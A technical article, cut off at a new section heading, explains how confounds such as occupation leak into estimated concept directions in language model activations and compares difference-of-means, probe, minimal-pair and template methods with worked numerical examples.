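# Estimating concept directions from counterfactual, minimal-pair and balanced data

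## How a correlated concept enters an estimated direction

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, and many properties of the text, such as its language, its sentiment, or the gender of the person it describes, correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. To find a direction, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, records the numbers, and computes a vector that separates the two sets. The vector helps researchers detect the property in new texts and change what the model writes, but its quality depends on the examples. If most of the women in the sample are nurses and most of the men are engineers, the vector that separates women from men also separates nurses from engineers.

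The target concept is the property whose direction the researcher wants to estimate, here gender. A confound is a property that is not part of the target concept but correlates with it in the sample, here occupation. Leakage is the part of an estimated direction that represents a confound. Its size depends on the sample and the estimation method, and in simple cases the researcher can calculate it exactly with a few lines of arithmetic.

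### Activations, directions and steering

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs one vector, called the activation or hidden state, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In Llama-2-7B, which several of the experiments below use, this vector has 4,096 entries. A concept direction is a vector in the same space along which the model represents the target concept. For example, activations from texts about women lie further along the gender direction than those from texts about men.

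Most work estimates a concept direction with either a difference of means or a linear probe. The difference of means is the average activation of the examples with the concept minus the average activation of the examples without it. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers train the weights to predict the label as well as possible, and often take the weight vector as the concept direction.

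Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) write the steered activation as h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the direction scaled to length one, and α is the strength. Contrastive activation addition, a standard steering method, uses the difference of means for v (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). Steering then adds any leakage in v to the activations along with the concept.

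### Directions from counterfactual pairs

Measuring the error in an estimated direction requires a definition of the clean direction that does not depend on a particular sample of texts. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built one from counterfactuals. They define a concept as a factor of variation that can change in isolation. Formally, it is a variable W that depends on the context and influences the model's next word, and its counterfactual outputs Y(W=0) and Y(W=1) differ only in the value of W. For the concept male⇒female, the output pairs include (man, woman) and (king, queen).

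Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if an output Y(W=w, Z=z) exists for every combination of their values. English⇒French and male⇒female are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English into both French and Russian at once. Gender and occupation are also separable, since male nurses and female engineers exist, even if a data set contains few of them.

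The direction then follows from the way a language model scores words. The model assigns a vector c to the context and a vector u to each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(c·u). Park and colleagues say that a concept has a direction in the space of word vectors if u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and the differences for all other counterfactual pairs are positive multiples of one vector. This vector also works as a probe. In the ratio of the two probabilities the normalising constant cancels, which leaves

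log P(queen)/P(king) = c·(u(queen) − u(king)),

so the log-odds of the female word are linear in the context vector, with the shared direction as coefficients. Only the scale varies from pair to pair.

A trained probe is also linear, but its direction can include concepts that are only correlated with the target. Park and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which French text is disproportionately about men. A probe trained on this corpus to recognise French can reduce its error by giving some weight to gender. A direction computed from English-French word pairs cannot include this correlation, because the words in each pair, such as "king" and "roi" or "queen" and "reine", have the same gender, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

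They looked for such directions in LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, countries and their capitals, and translations between languages. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and male⇒female had 11. For each pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs to get a direction, then projected the left-out pair's difference onto it. For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random word pairs onto the concept direction. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs aligned with the direction far better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as (bus, seats), which does not seem to have a linear representation.

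This is good evidence that the pairs for a concept agree with one another, but weaker evidence that their shared direction represents only that concept, because any other difference common to all the pairs would align just as well. One of the pairs for frequent⇒infrequent is (bad, terrible), and "terrible" is stronger than "bad" as well as rarer. If most of the rarer synonyms were stronger, the direction would contain intensity too. Other experiments in the paper partly address this concern. The French⇒Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. Steering towards female raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

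The result also applies only to the vectors of single-token words at the model's output, not to the activations of intermediate layers, where researchers usually probe and steer. For contexts, Park and colleagues' definition requires pairs of prompts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England", which change the probability of the target concept but not of any concept separable from it. They note that such pairs are hard to find in practice. Researchers therefore often use ordinary labeled texts, in which the target concept is correlated with other concepts.

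### A worked example: nurses and engineers

Take 1,000 short biographies, half of women and half of men, with these occupations:

| | Nurse (z = 1) | Engineer (z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman (y = 1) | 450 | 50 |
| Man (y = 0) | 50 | 450 |

Suppose that a model represents both properties linearly, so that the activation for a biography is

h = y·*a* + z·*b* + noise.

Here *a* is the gender direction and *b* is the occupation direction, and they are orthogonal unit vectors. The noise includes everything else about the biographies and has mean zero in each of the four groups. The aim is to recover *a*.

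Of the 500 women 90% are nurses, so their mean activation is *a* + 0.9*b*. Of the 500 men 10% are nurses, and their mean is 0.1*b*. The difference of means is *a* + 0.8*b*. For any other proportions the same subtraction gives

difference of means = *a* + (P(z=1 | y=1) − P(z=1 | y=0))·*b*.

The second term is the leakage. It equals the occupation direction multiplied by the difference between the share of nurses among women and the share among men. A common measure of the resulting error is the cosine between the estimate and *a*, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. Here the cosine is 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees.

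A million biographies in the same proportions would still give *a* + 0.8*b*, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error, which these figures leave out. The leakage also grows with how strongly the activations represent the confound. If occupation moved the activation twice as far as gender does, the cosine would fall to 0.53 with the same 1,000 people. Every other property that is unevenly distributed between the two classes adds its own term. Xenos and colleagues, who tested the effect by deliberately skewing the topics in their data, name topic, writing style and length as properties that typically enter a difference of means.

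The average male engineer is at zero on both axes. Steering by adding *a* + 0.8*b* moves this point to 1 on the gender axis and 0.8 on the occupation axis, much closer to the average female nurse than to the average female engineer.

Real data sets produce the same pattern. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties occur together, mostly in pictures of men. It estimated a direction for each attribute by a method that amounts to a difference of means, and attributes that often occurred together got similar directions. Steering an image generator towards "necktie" could also add a moustache to the face.

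In text, the confound is often the topic. *CG-Probes* (2026) grades patients' queries on several scales and warns that queries about liver metastases differ from queries about parking on all of them. A direction estimated for the grade can then largely represent the query's topic. The risk is greatest when a few directions hold most of the variance in the representation, as when *b* is long in the example.

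The confound can be the answer label itself. A researcher who wants a model to reason better about whether one sentence follows from another might subtract the mean activation on failures from the mean on successes. If the failures are concentrated in one class, the gap between that class's share of the failures and its share of the successes approaches one, and the vector comes close to the mean for "entailment" minus the mean for "contradiction". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this case. Using the first principal component of the contrasting activations instead of their mean difference did not fix the problem, and steering with that vector lowered accuracy on the entailment examples to 44.2%.

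### Why a probe leaks differently

A probe accounts for how much the activations vary within each class, which a difference of means ignores. Linear discriminant analysis, the probe with the simplest formula, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, so that directions in which members of the same class differ widely receive less weight. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) obtained the same probe by correcting a difference of means for covariance. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, gives the same direction in large samples if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, as Sadeghi and Becker note. The biographies deviate slightly from that condition because occupation takes only two values.

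Let the noise have variance 0.1 in every dimension. Within each gender, the variance along *a* is then 0.1. Along *b* it is larger, because women differ among themselves in occupation and so do men. A property that 90% of a class share has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which brings the total to 0.19. Dividing each component of *a* + 0.8*b* by its variance gives

*a*/0.1 + 0.8*b*/0.19 ≈ 10*a* + 4.2*b*.

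The probe contains 0.42 units of occupation for each unit of gender, compared with 0.8 in the difference of means, and its cosine with *a* rises to 0.92. It improves because the 50 female engineers and 50 male nurses make occupation vary within each gender, which makes occupation an unreliable predictor of gender.

Some leakage remains because it improves prediction. A classifier that predicts gender from the component along *a* alone gets 5.7% of the biographies wrong, while the discriminant gets 3.7% wrong. With the discriminant, the error rate drops to 1.9% for female nurses and male engineers but rises to 20% for female engineers and male nurses. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a direction is free of the correlated concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) makes the same point using probes built to exploit spurious correlations.

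How much a probe leaks depends on how noisy the target is. With noise variance s, the discriminant has 0.8·s/(s + 0.09) units of occupation per unit of gender, which is 0.73 when s is 1 and 0.08 when s is 0.01. Leakage can remain even when the target alone suffices for perfect classification. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for maximum-margin classifiers, to which unpenalised logistic regression converges when the classes are separable. Suppose a classifier uses only the target and makes no mistakes. If the confound happens to separate the few examples closest to the boundary by label, a small weight on the confound pushes all of them away from it. This widens the margin, so training produces a classifier that uses the confound, although its accuracy is no better. Their example is a gender probe that tilts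 towards profession.

When the correlation is perfect, a probe has no advantage over the difference of means. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) constructs a miniature language in which the verb "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural, so the verb completely determines the number. After the true number direction is removed, the rest of the representation still carries all 0.88 bits of information about number. In the biographies, the equivalent would be a sample with no female engineers and no male nurses. Occupation would not vary within a gender, and the discriminant and the difference of means would both point along *a* + *b*.

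### What regularisation does to the leakage

In practice nobody inverts the covariance matrix as it stands. It has thousands of rows, and researchers seldom have enough examples to estimate it, so they regularise: they add a constant λ to the variance in every direction, or penalise large weights, which has the same effect. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the formula for a probe fitted by ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the weight equals the component's covariance with the target divided by its variance plus a penalty term. As the penalty grows, the denominators become nearly equal and the covariance alone decides the direction. With two classes, that direction is the difference of means. In the running example the leakage returns on the way:

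| λ added to each variance | Units of *b* per unit of *a* | Cosine with *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant analysis) | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| very large (difference of means) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Regularisation can still help, despite the results in the table. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the birth year of named people in Llama-2-7B and tested each direction by swapping its component between two people's activations. With the unpenalised probe, the swap had practically no effect on the decade the model predicted. With a well-chosen penalty, the error fell by about half, from 13.7 to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction they had trained on the outcome of the swaps. Without a penalty, the fit gives large weights to directions in which the activations hardly vary and which correlate with the target by accident. A penalty reduces these weights, but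 it does little against a confound like occupation, which varies a good deal and whose covariance with gender is not due to sampling chance.

Sadeghi and Becker found a similar preference across three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared directions ranging from the discriminant to the difference of means, at equal side effects on unrelated text. The best directions for classifying truthfulness and sentiment had a λ near the average within-class variance. The best directions for steering had a λ between 10 and 316 times that value, well towards the difference of means. Neither study introduced a known confound, but together with the table, their results suggest that the estimates people choose for steering have nearly the full leakage.

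A second reason not to rely on the covariance correction is that it can give the probe a leak of the opposite sign when the data are balanced. This can happen with a kind of feature that Marks and Tegmark describe, which varies independently of the target but whose direction is not orthogonal to the target's. If the biographies were perfectly balanced and *a* and *b* had a cosine of 0.5, the difference of means would be exactly *a*. The discriminant would tilt away from *b* to cancel the interference from occupation, giving about 10*a* − 3.6*b*, which has a cosine of 0.94 with *a*.

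Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured errors of this sort in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp, into some pictures and treated the resulting change in activation as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, and on all three of their controlled data sets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, although the support vector machine separated the classes better. This is consistent with the probe's advantage in the table, because averaging removes variation that is independent of the label, however strong, but keeps variation that correlates with it.

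The two estimates may also be similar, but their agreement does not show that either is correct. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means and found average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, and of 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. In the running example, the discriminant and the difference of means have a cosine of 0.96, and both contain occupation. *ICON decomposition* (2026) attributes the shared failure to analysing one concept at a time, which leaves no way to separate a concept's own contribution from that of correlated concepts.

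A confound is easier to remove from a difference of means than from a probe. Its leakage into the difference of means depends on how imbalanced the data are and how strongly the model represents the confound, and balancing the data removes it. Leakage into a probe also depends on the noise, the regularization penalty and the angle between the concept and confound directions.

### Two ways to break the correlation

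The goal is to eliminate the gap P(z=1 | y=1) − P(z=1 | y=0), which is 0.8 in the biographies. One way is to change the data. A researcher can write pairs of texts that differ only in gender, add a copy of each biography with the gender changed, or collect enough biographies of female engineers and male nurses to make all four groups the same size. *CG-Probes* also changes the data, pairing each patient query with a higher-graded variant on the same topic.

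The main objection to using counterfactual texts used to be the difficulty of producing them. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) argued that an explanation based on correlations cannot show which of two correlated concepts caused a prediction, and that comparing a text with its counterfactual would show this. But they considered generating such texts automatically intractable in most cases, so they trained a language model to remove the concept from its representations instead. Two years later, Park and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 to generate the word pairs for eight of their 27 concepts.

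The other way is to keep the 1,000 biographies and change how the estimate uses them. A researcher can give more weight to the 100 people in the small groups, discard most of the 900 in the large ones, or compare women with men within each occupation. These methods work only if the small groups contain examples. Guerner and colleagues' miniature language has no plural of "go", so the researcher would have to add sentences that contain one. This is possible because number and choice of verb are causally separable. When two concepts are not causally separable, as with English⇒French and English⇒Russian, some of the four groups must stay empty whatever text the researcher collects.

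## Minimal pairs that differ only in the target concept

A minimal pair is two inputs that should differ only in the target concept. For example, "The nurse finished her shift" and "The nurse finished his shift" are a minimal pair for gender. Both sentences are about a nurse, so subtracting one activation from the other removes occupation, no matter how rare male nurses are in ordinary text. To estimate a direction, a researcher decides what belongs to the concept, writes the pairs, chooses the token at which to read the activations, subtracts within each pair and combines the differences. Park and colleagues use word pairs to apply the same idea to single words at the model's output.

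### Deciding what belongs to the concept

An editor can replace only the pronoun, or the first name as well, to change the gender in the biography "Daniela Lopez is a nurse. She trained in Leeds." If the concept is everything that tells a reader the person is a woman, it includes first names, titles such as "Mrs" and nouns such as "mother". If the concept is only the gender that pronouns express, the name must stay fixed, and an initial is better than "Daniela", which would clash with "he".

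Names also suggest age, nationality and class. Changing "Daniela" to "Daniel" affects these very little, but changing it to "Nigel" affects all three. The editor also has to keep occupation, length, tense, tone and punctuation the same.

Even for gender, it can be hard to tell whether a pair differs only in the target concept. Fabien, a researcher writing for the organisation SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, an older language model with six billion parameters. One test pair was "Arden loves to dance, but" and "Arden loves to fight, but", after which the model was supposed to favour "she" or "he". Neither text gives Arden's gender, and the two differ only in an activity that people associate with women or men. The pair is a reasonable test of how broadly a gender direction applies, but using it to estimate the direction would build the stereotype into it.

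### Word lists, templates and edits

Word lists are the easiest source of minimal pairs because linguists have already compiled many of them. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, reused the lists for Park and colleagues' 27 concepts. Their list for male⇒female has 52 pairs, such as (actor, actress), compared with the 11 single-token pairs in Park and colleagues' experiment. A lone word has no context that could vary by accident, but researchers are limited to the pairs that exist in the language. The list for thing⇒color includes (ant, black), which changes the part of speech from noun to adjective as well as the meaning from an insect to its colour.

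Loose pairs of this kind can still score well. Liu and colleagues searched sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many rarely active features, for the feature that best matched a probe for each concept. Across three models, the best feature's correlation with the probe was 0.90 to 0.95 for thing⇒color and 0.33 to 0.72 for male⇒female. The thing⇒color pairs also contrast nouns with adjectives, which is easy to detect and could explain their higher correlations.

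Templates can produce minimal pairs by changing one word in a fixed sentence. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate both text and images. For each of eight concepts, they had a language model list 100 subjects, then put each subject into the template "a {subject} is {pole}" once with each pole. This produced pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", or "an oven is clean" and "an oven is dirty". Such a set takes almost no effort to produce.

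Every emotion pair ends in the same two words, "happy" and "sad". These words also differ in spelling, in frequency and in the phrases they usually occur in. Because these differences are common to all 100 pairs, changing the subject cannot average them out. When Zeng and colleagues added the text-derived emotion vector while the models generated images, it had on average 95% of the effect of a vector estimated from images, so the vector does contain emotion. But this result doesn't show how much of the vector is specific to the two words. Adding synonyms such as "cheerful" and "gloomy" would make that part smaller.

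People can also write the pairs by hand. For gender, Fabien wrote five training patterns, with many ways of filling in each, and eleven test patterns. One training pattern pairs "She took" with "He took", and one test pattern pairs "but her favorite color is" with "but his favorite color is". A person can notice when a change makes a sentence unnatural, but works slowly. For a second concept, American political left and right, Fabien wrote a third as many inputs as for gender.

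Generative models can now make edits that once required an artist or a translator. Zeng and colleagues generated baseline pictures and had an image-editing model create two versions of each, one for each pole of the concept. For example, the same person would look happy in one version and sad in the other. They instructed the model to preserve pose, clothing, background and lighting. They inspected every pair and redid the edits that had failed, which were fewer than 5% of the total.

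They also used models to write sentence pairs that differ in language, such as "I love apples" and "J'adore des pommes". The French sentence has the wrong article, since a native speaker would write "les pommes". The pair therefore differs in fluency as well as language. If the error recurred in other pairs, the French direction would partly represent bad grammar.

### Contrastive pairs that also change topic and genre

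Papers on steering often use the term "contrastive pair" for two prompts that differ in the target concept and in much else. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for five traits, using 50 contrastive pairs per trait. Their example for formality pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". This also changes the genre from an email to a text message, the recipient to a friend, and the task from summarising to chatting. If the other pairs follow the same pattern, the average difference includes all of these changes. "Draft a formal email" and "Draft a casual email", with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would be much closer to a minimal pair.

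The pairs for the other traits vary in how closely they are matched. The sentiment prompts both ask for a product review, one enthusiastic and one negative. The truthfulness prompts ask for either an accurate summary of an event or invented details about it, which changes the kind of text as well as its truth. The politeness prompts ask for either a diplomatic response to a colleague's criticism or a blunt reply to a critic. The agreeableness prompts ask for either support for a colleague's proposal or sharp pushback. The politeness and agreeableness contrasts are so similar that their directions probably overlap.

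A vector from loose pairs may still steer well. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random orthogonal vectors to their directions and found that the steering effect hardly changed, with average standardised differences of 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in another. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish which direction represents a concept. Unlike a random vector, a genre direction would probably affect the output, but a classifier that scores only formality might not detect that the model had also started writing emails.

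In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) used no edited pairs. They built a sentiment vector from the means of unrelated positive and negative sentences. For truthfulness, they compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Matching the questions removes differences in subject matter between them, but a correct answer may still be longer or more cautious than an incorrect one.

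### Choosing the token

A text has one activation per token, so the researcher must choose which activations to subtract. The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so two sentences that begin identically have identical activations until the first token that differs. Only the activations from that token onward contain information about the edit.

Zeng and colleagues used the activation at the last token, which in their template is the changed word. The signal is strongest there, but the activation also encodes which word it is. Multiple-choice pairs have the same problem. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) used questions such as a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. The two members of a pair share the same question and differ only in the final answer letter, "A" or "B", where Braun recorded the activation.

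Subtracting the two sides of a pair cancels everything in the question, but not the difference between the answer letters. If the target behaviour corresponds to "B" in a share q of the pairs, the average contains (2q − 1) times the difference between the two letters. This factor is 0.8 when "B" is the target answer in 90% of the pairs, and zero when it is the target answer in half of them.

A later token that both texts share avoids this. The last token is the same in "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is", so any difference there must be information the model has carried forward from the pronoun. However, the model may have carried forward only what it needs to predict the next word.

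### Combining the differences

The usual way to combine the differences is to average them. Braun points out that this average equals the difference between the means of the two sets of texts. Re-pairing the texts at random would not change it. Pairs therefore help because the two sets are written to match, so their means differ only by what the edits changed.

In *One Concept at a Time*, Sood (2025) uses principal components instead. The first component is the direction along which the squared differences have the largest sum, and Sood suggests keeping up to about ten components for concepts with several facets. Standard software subtracts the mean difference first, but the researcher must skip this step because the mean difference is the main estimate of the concept. The sign of each component is arbitrary, so the researcher has to orient it with the labels.

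Averaging the differences is safer than taking their first principal component when edits have large but inconsistent side effects. Suppose that changing gender moves the activation one unit along *a*. Half the edits also lengthen the text, which moves the activation 1.5 units along a length direction, and the other half shorten it, which moves the activation 1.5 units the opposite way. The length changes cancel in the average, which is exactly *a*. But the mean squared difference is 2.25 along the length direction and 1 along *a*, so the first principal component is the length direction.

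Principal components of the activations themselves may not capture the concept, because texts can vary most in something unrelated to it. Venkatesh and Kurapath compared such a component with the average difference for the same pairs and found cosines from −0.54 to 0.32.

### Why unrecorded properties cancel

In the biographies, both members of a pair have the same occupation, so the term z·*b* cancels. The contributions of the person's home town, the writing style and any other property that the edit leaves alone cancel too. The researcher does not have to label these properties or even know that they exist, whereas methods that balance or reweight existing texts need a label for each confound.

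Cancellation also makes the estimate more precise. Let σ² be the variance of the activations along some axis among texts of one gender, and let ρ be the correlation between the two members of a pair along that axis. The variance of one difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

and the average of n independent pairs has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. For two unrelated sets of n texts, ρ is zero and the variance is 2σ²/n. If ρ is 0.9, pairs reduce the variance to a tenth, so 100 pairs are as precise as 1,000 unrelated texts of each gender.

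The table applies the formula to the running example, with a noise variance of 0.1 in each of 4,096 dimensions. It gives the approximate cosine between the estimate and *a*, assuming occupation is balanced and the edits have no side effects.

| Texts of each gender | Unrelated texts (ρ = 0) | Pairs with ρ = 0.5 | Pairs with ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 500 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
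| 5,000 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The tenfold saving depends only on ρ, but the cosines also rely on the assumption of equal noise in every dimension. Real activations vary much more in some dimensions than in others.

A language model produces the same activation every time it processes the same text. If gender always added exactly *a* and the edits were perfect, ρ would be 1 and a single pair would be enough. In practice, the differences vary between pairs because the effect of changing a word depends on the words around it. Early steering work used single pairs, such as "Love" and "Hate", while later methods average over hundreds. Braun chose 250 pairs per vector after checking how quickly the estimates converged.

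The formula assumes independent pairs, but 100 sentences from one template are not independent. If each template shifts the difference by its own amount, with variance τ², then using k templates adds τ²/k to the variance, and filling in the same templates more often does not reduce this term. The dataset should therefore cover as wide a variety of pairs as possible, with the two members of each pair kept as similar as possible.

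### Edits that do too much

An edit side effect is any change, other than the intended one, that an edit makes to the text or to its activation. Subtraction cannot remove it, because only one member of the pair has it. The expected result is

average difference = *a* + average edit side effect.

Suppose that 30% of the edits also make the tone warmer, moving the activation by one unit along a tone direction *t*. The average is then *a* + 0.3*t*, which has a cosine of 0.96 with *a* if *a* and *t* are orthogonal. Adding pairs makes the estimate of 0.3 more precise but doesn't remove the tone component, whose sampling error is already below 0.05 with 100 pairs. The first principal component would be slightly worse here, at about *a* + 0.37*t*, because squaring gives more weight to the pairs with the largest changes.

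The tone changes would cancel if 15% of the edits made the text warmer and 15% made it colder. Sood's method assumes that incidental changes average out in this way over many pairs. That is plausible for the slips of several independent writers, but less so for a single template or editing model, which may make the same change every time. If every edit shifted the tone by one unit, the cosine would be 0.71, below the 0.78 of the original unbalanced biographies.

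Sentences in a pair can have the same content and still produce activations that differ in more than the target concept. Zeng and colleagues' English–French pairs have the same content in both languages, but adding the French direction during image generation gave the people in the images more feminine features. It also made the surroundings older and more ornate, with mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters. Perhaps the French sentences contained more feminine grammatical forms, or perhaps the model associates French with femininity. Rewriting the pairs would help only in the first case, because even a perfect translation would carry the model's association.

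### Edits that do too little

An edit that changes pronouns but not names leaves out part of the gender concept. Suppose the gender direction is *a* = 0.8*p* + 0.6*q*, where *p* and *q* are orthogonal unit vectors for the contributions of pronouns and names. Pairs that change only the pronouns give 0.8*p*, which has a cosine of 0.8 with *a*. If half the edits also change the name, the average difference is 0.8*p* + 0.3*q* and the cosine rises to 0.96. Pronoun-only edits also create texts in which "Daniela" is "he", so the difference can include the contrast between consistent and contradictory text.

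Edits that fail completely do less damage, since they shorten the average without changing its direction. If a fifth of the edits changed nothing about gender, the average would be 0.8*a*. But any side effects would then make up a larger share of it. With the earlier tone shift, the average would be 0.8*a* + 0.3*t*, and its cosine with *a* would fall from 0.96 to 0.94.

### When a perfect edit changes how typical a text is

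Changing "her" to "his" makes a text about a nurse less typical and a text about an engineer more typical. This shift is unavoidable because typicality depends on the combination of gender and occupation.

Suppose a stereotypical text lies one unit further along a typicality direction *u* than a counter-stereotypical one. The woman's version minus the man's is then *a* + *u* for nurses and *a* − *u* for engineers. If a share p of the pairs are about nurses and the rest are about engineers, the average difference is *a* + (2p − 1)*u*.

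If a researcher writes a partner for all 1,000 biographies, 500 pairs are about nurses and 500 are about engineers, so typicality cancels. It cancels completely only if a male nurse is as atypical for the model as a female engineer. Editing only the 500 women's biographies halves the work but leaves typicality in the average, because 450 of these women are nurses. The average becomes *a* + 0.8*u*, and its cosine with *a* is 0.78, the same as before any pairs were written.

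### Sood's checks

Sood proposes running four groups of checks before relying on a direction estimated from pairs. Applying them to 500 biography pairs with ρ = 0.9 shows which problems they can detect.

The first check is whether the differences have low rank, meaning that a few principal components account for most of their variation. Sood also measures how well those components reconstruct each difference. This check can be too strict. In the example, gender contributes 1 to the average squared length of a difference and the noise contributes about 82, so the first component explains less than 2% of the total. Yet the average of the 500 pairs has a cosine of 0.93 with *a*, because averaging reduces the noise in the individual pairs.

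Sood then tests stability by splitting the pairs at random into two halves, estimating the direction from each half and measuring the angle between the two estimates. In the example, their cosine is about 0.75, which reflects the sampling error of 250 pairs. If 30% of the edits also shift the tone, both estimates contain the same 0.3*t* and the cosine rises slightly to 0.77. A split-half test therefore measures sampling noise and cannot detect a systematic side effect.

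Comparing pairs from different templates or domains is more informative, and Sood also recommends it. Nurse pairs alone would give *a* + *u* and engineer pairs alone *a* − *u*, which are orthogonal. Braun compared seven types of prompt for the same behaviours and found that they produced clearly different directions, though these steered about equally well.

A third group of checks tests whether the direction tracks the concept. The projection of each difference onto the direction should have the right sign and correlate with human or model ratings of the change in the concept.

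The last group tests for entanglement. For each pair, Sood measures the change in length, sentiment, topic and perplexity (how surprising the text is to a language model) and correlates it with the projection onto the direction. This works when a side effect occurs in some pairs and not in others. If every edit makes the tone warmer by the same amount, there is no variation in tone change to correlate, even though the leakage is at its largest. Checking whether the average change in each measure is zero would catch these uniform shifts, but only in properties the researcher thinks to measure.

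Sood also compares the directions for different concepts. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on their 27 word lists, multiplying the average difference for each concept by the weights of classifiers trained on the same pairs. The result was close to an identity matrix, meaning that each classifier aligned much more with its own concept than with the others. This is good evidence that the 27 concepts do not overlap much, but it does not test for confounds outside the list.

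Sood combines the scores into a verdict. If the result is clean, the researcher can interpret effects along the direction as effects of the concept within that model's representation. If it is noisy, any later estimate is exploratory. If the differences have no low-rank structure, change from sample to sample or fail to follow the concept, the researcher should reject the direction and not claim to have isolated the concept. Sood sets no numerical thresholds, so the verdict depends on judgement.

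The option to reject matters because good pairs do not guarantee that a direction exists. Zeng and colleagues' sentences "a flower is on the left" and "a flower is on the right" differ as little as their emotion pairs do, but the resulting vector had at best a minor effect on the three models' text. Braun found that the agreement between pair differences, measured by their cosine with the average difference, predicted how reliably a vector steered Llama-2-7B-Chat across 36 behaviours. Unlike the average difference, this measure depends on which texts are paired. It helps identify concepts that one direction represents poorly, though pairs that share an unintended difference also agree with one another.

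### Concepts without minimal pairs

Some properties cannot change without changing others. The clearest case is concepts that are not causally separable, but there are also practical cases. Changing a text's topic from medicine to law means replacing most of its content. In pictures, size and distance are hard to vary separately. Zeng and colleagues' instructions for "large" and for "near" both made the subject fill more of the frame. Braun suggests that toxicity and negative sentiment may be inherently entangled, since toxic text is usually negative. A writer can find exceptions, such as a friendly insult, but pairs made only of exceptions would represent a small part of the concept.

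Truth is difficult to isolate for a different reason. Fabien used statements such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is London". The two statements name different cities, so they also differ slightly in subject matter. Averaging over many different facts can cancel out the effect of the cities. But the true ending of a well-known fact is also the more common one, and averaging doesn't remove this difference because it has the same sign in every pair. Lie-detection probes that use paired answers have a similar problem.

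Fabien concluded that the method suits only concepts for which near-identical pairs are easy to write. The political pairs, in which a Republican or Democratic state "is said to be" red or blue, worked poorly. Fabien could not tell whether the dataset was too small and noisy or whether GPT-J had no clear direction for politics. Replacing the pairs with questions that require knowledge of the concept worked much worse, even for gender.

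### Labour and narrowness

Liu and colleagues described writing new counterfactual sentences as "highly non-trivial, even for human annotators", because the writer has to change one aspect of the meaning while controlling the context precisely. They based this judgement on earlier work, including Park and colleagues', not on an annotation trial. They therefore reused the word lists and called for more high-quality pairs.

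Zeng and colleagues' work a year later suggests that most of the labour has moved from writing to checking. Models produced their subjects, sentences and pictures, but the researchers inspected all 800 image pairs themselves. A human check catches only side effects the checker can see, so it would not have revealed that the French direction changes how people look in pictures.

The narrowness of the texts is harder to fix. A direction estimated from sentences like "a chef is happy" is based on four-word statements that end with the emotion, while most real texts are longer and express emotion indirectly. Directions from narrow pairs can still generalise. Fabien trained a direction on simple English sentences by searching for the vector whose component, when swapped between the two sentences in a pair, best swapped the model's predictions. This direction also worked on harder sentences and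 on French ones.

Later experiments made Fabien less confident. The method did much worse on ordinary web text with pronouns and names swapped automatically, whereas the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the gender direction from the activations also didn't consistently reduce bias on standard benchmarks.

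## Adding counterfactual versions of natural examples

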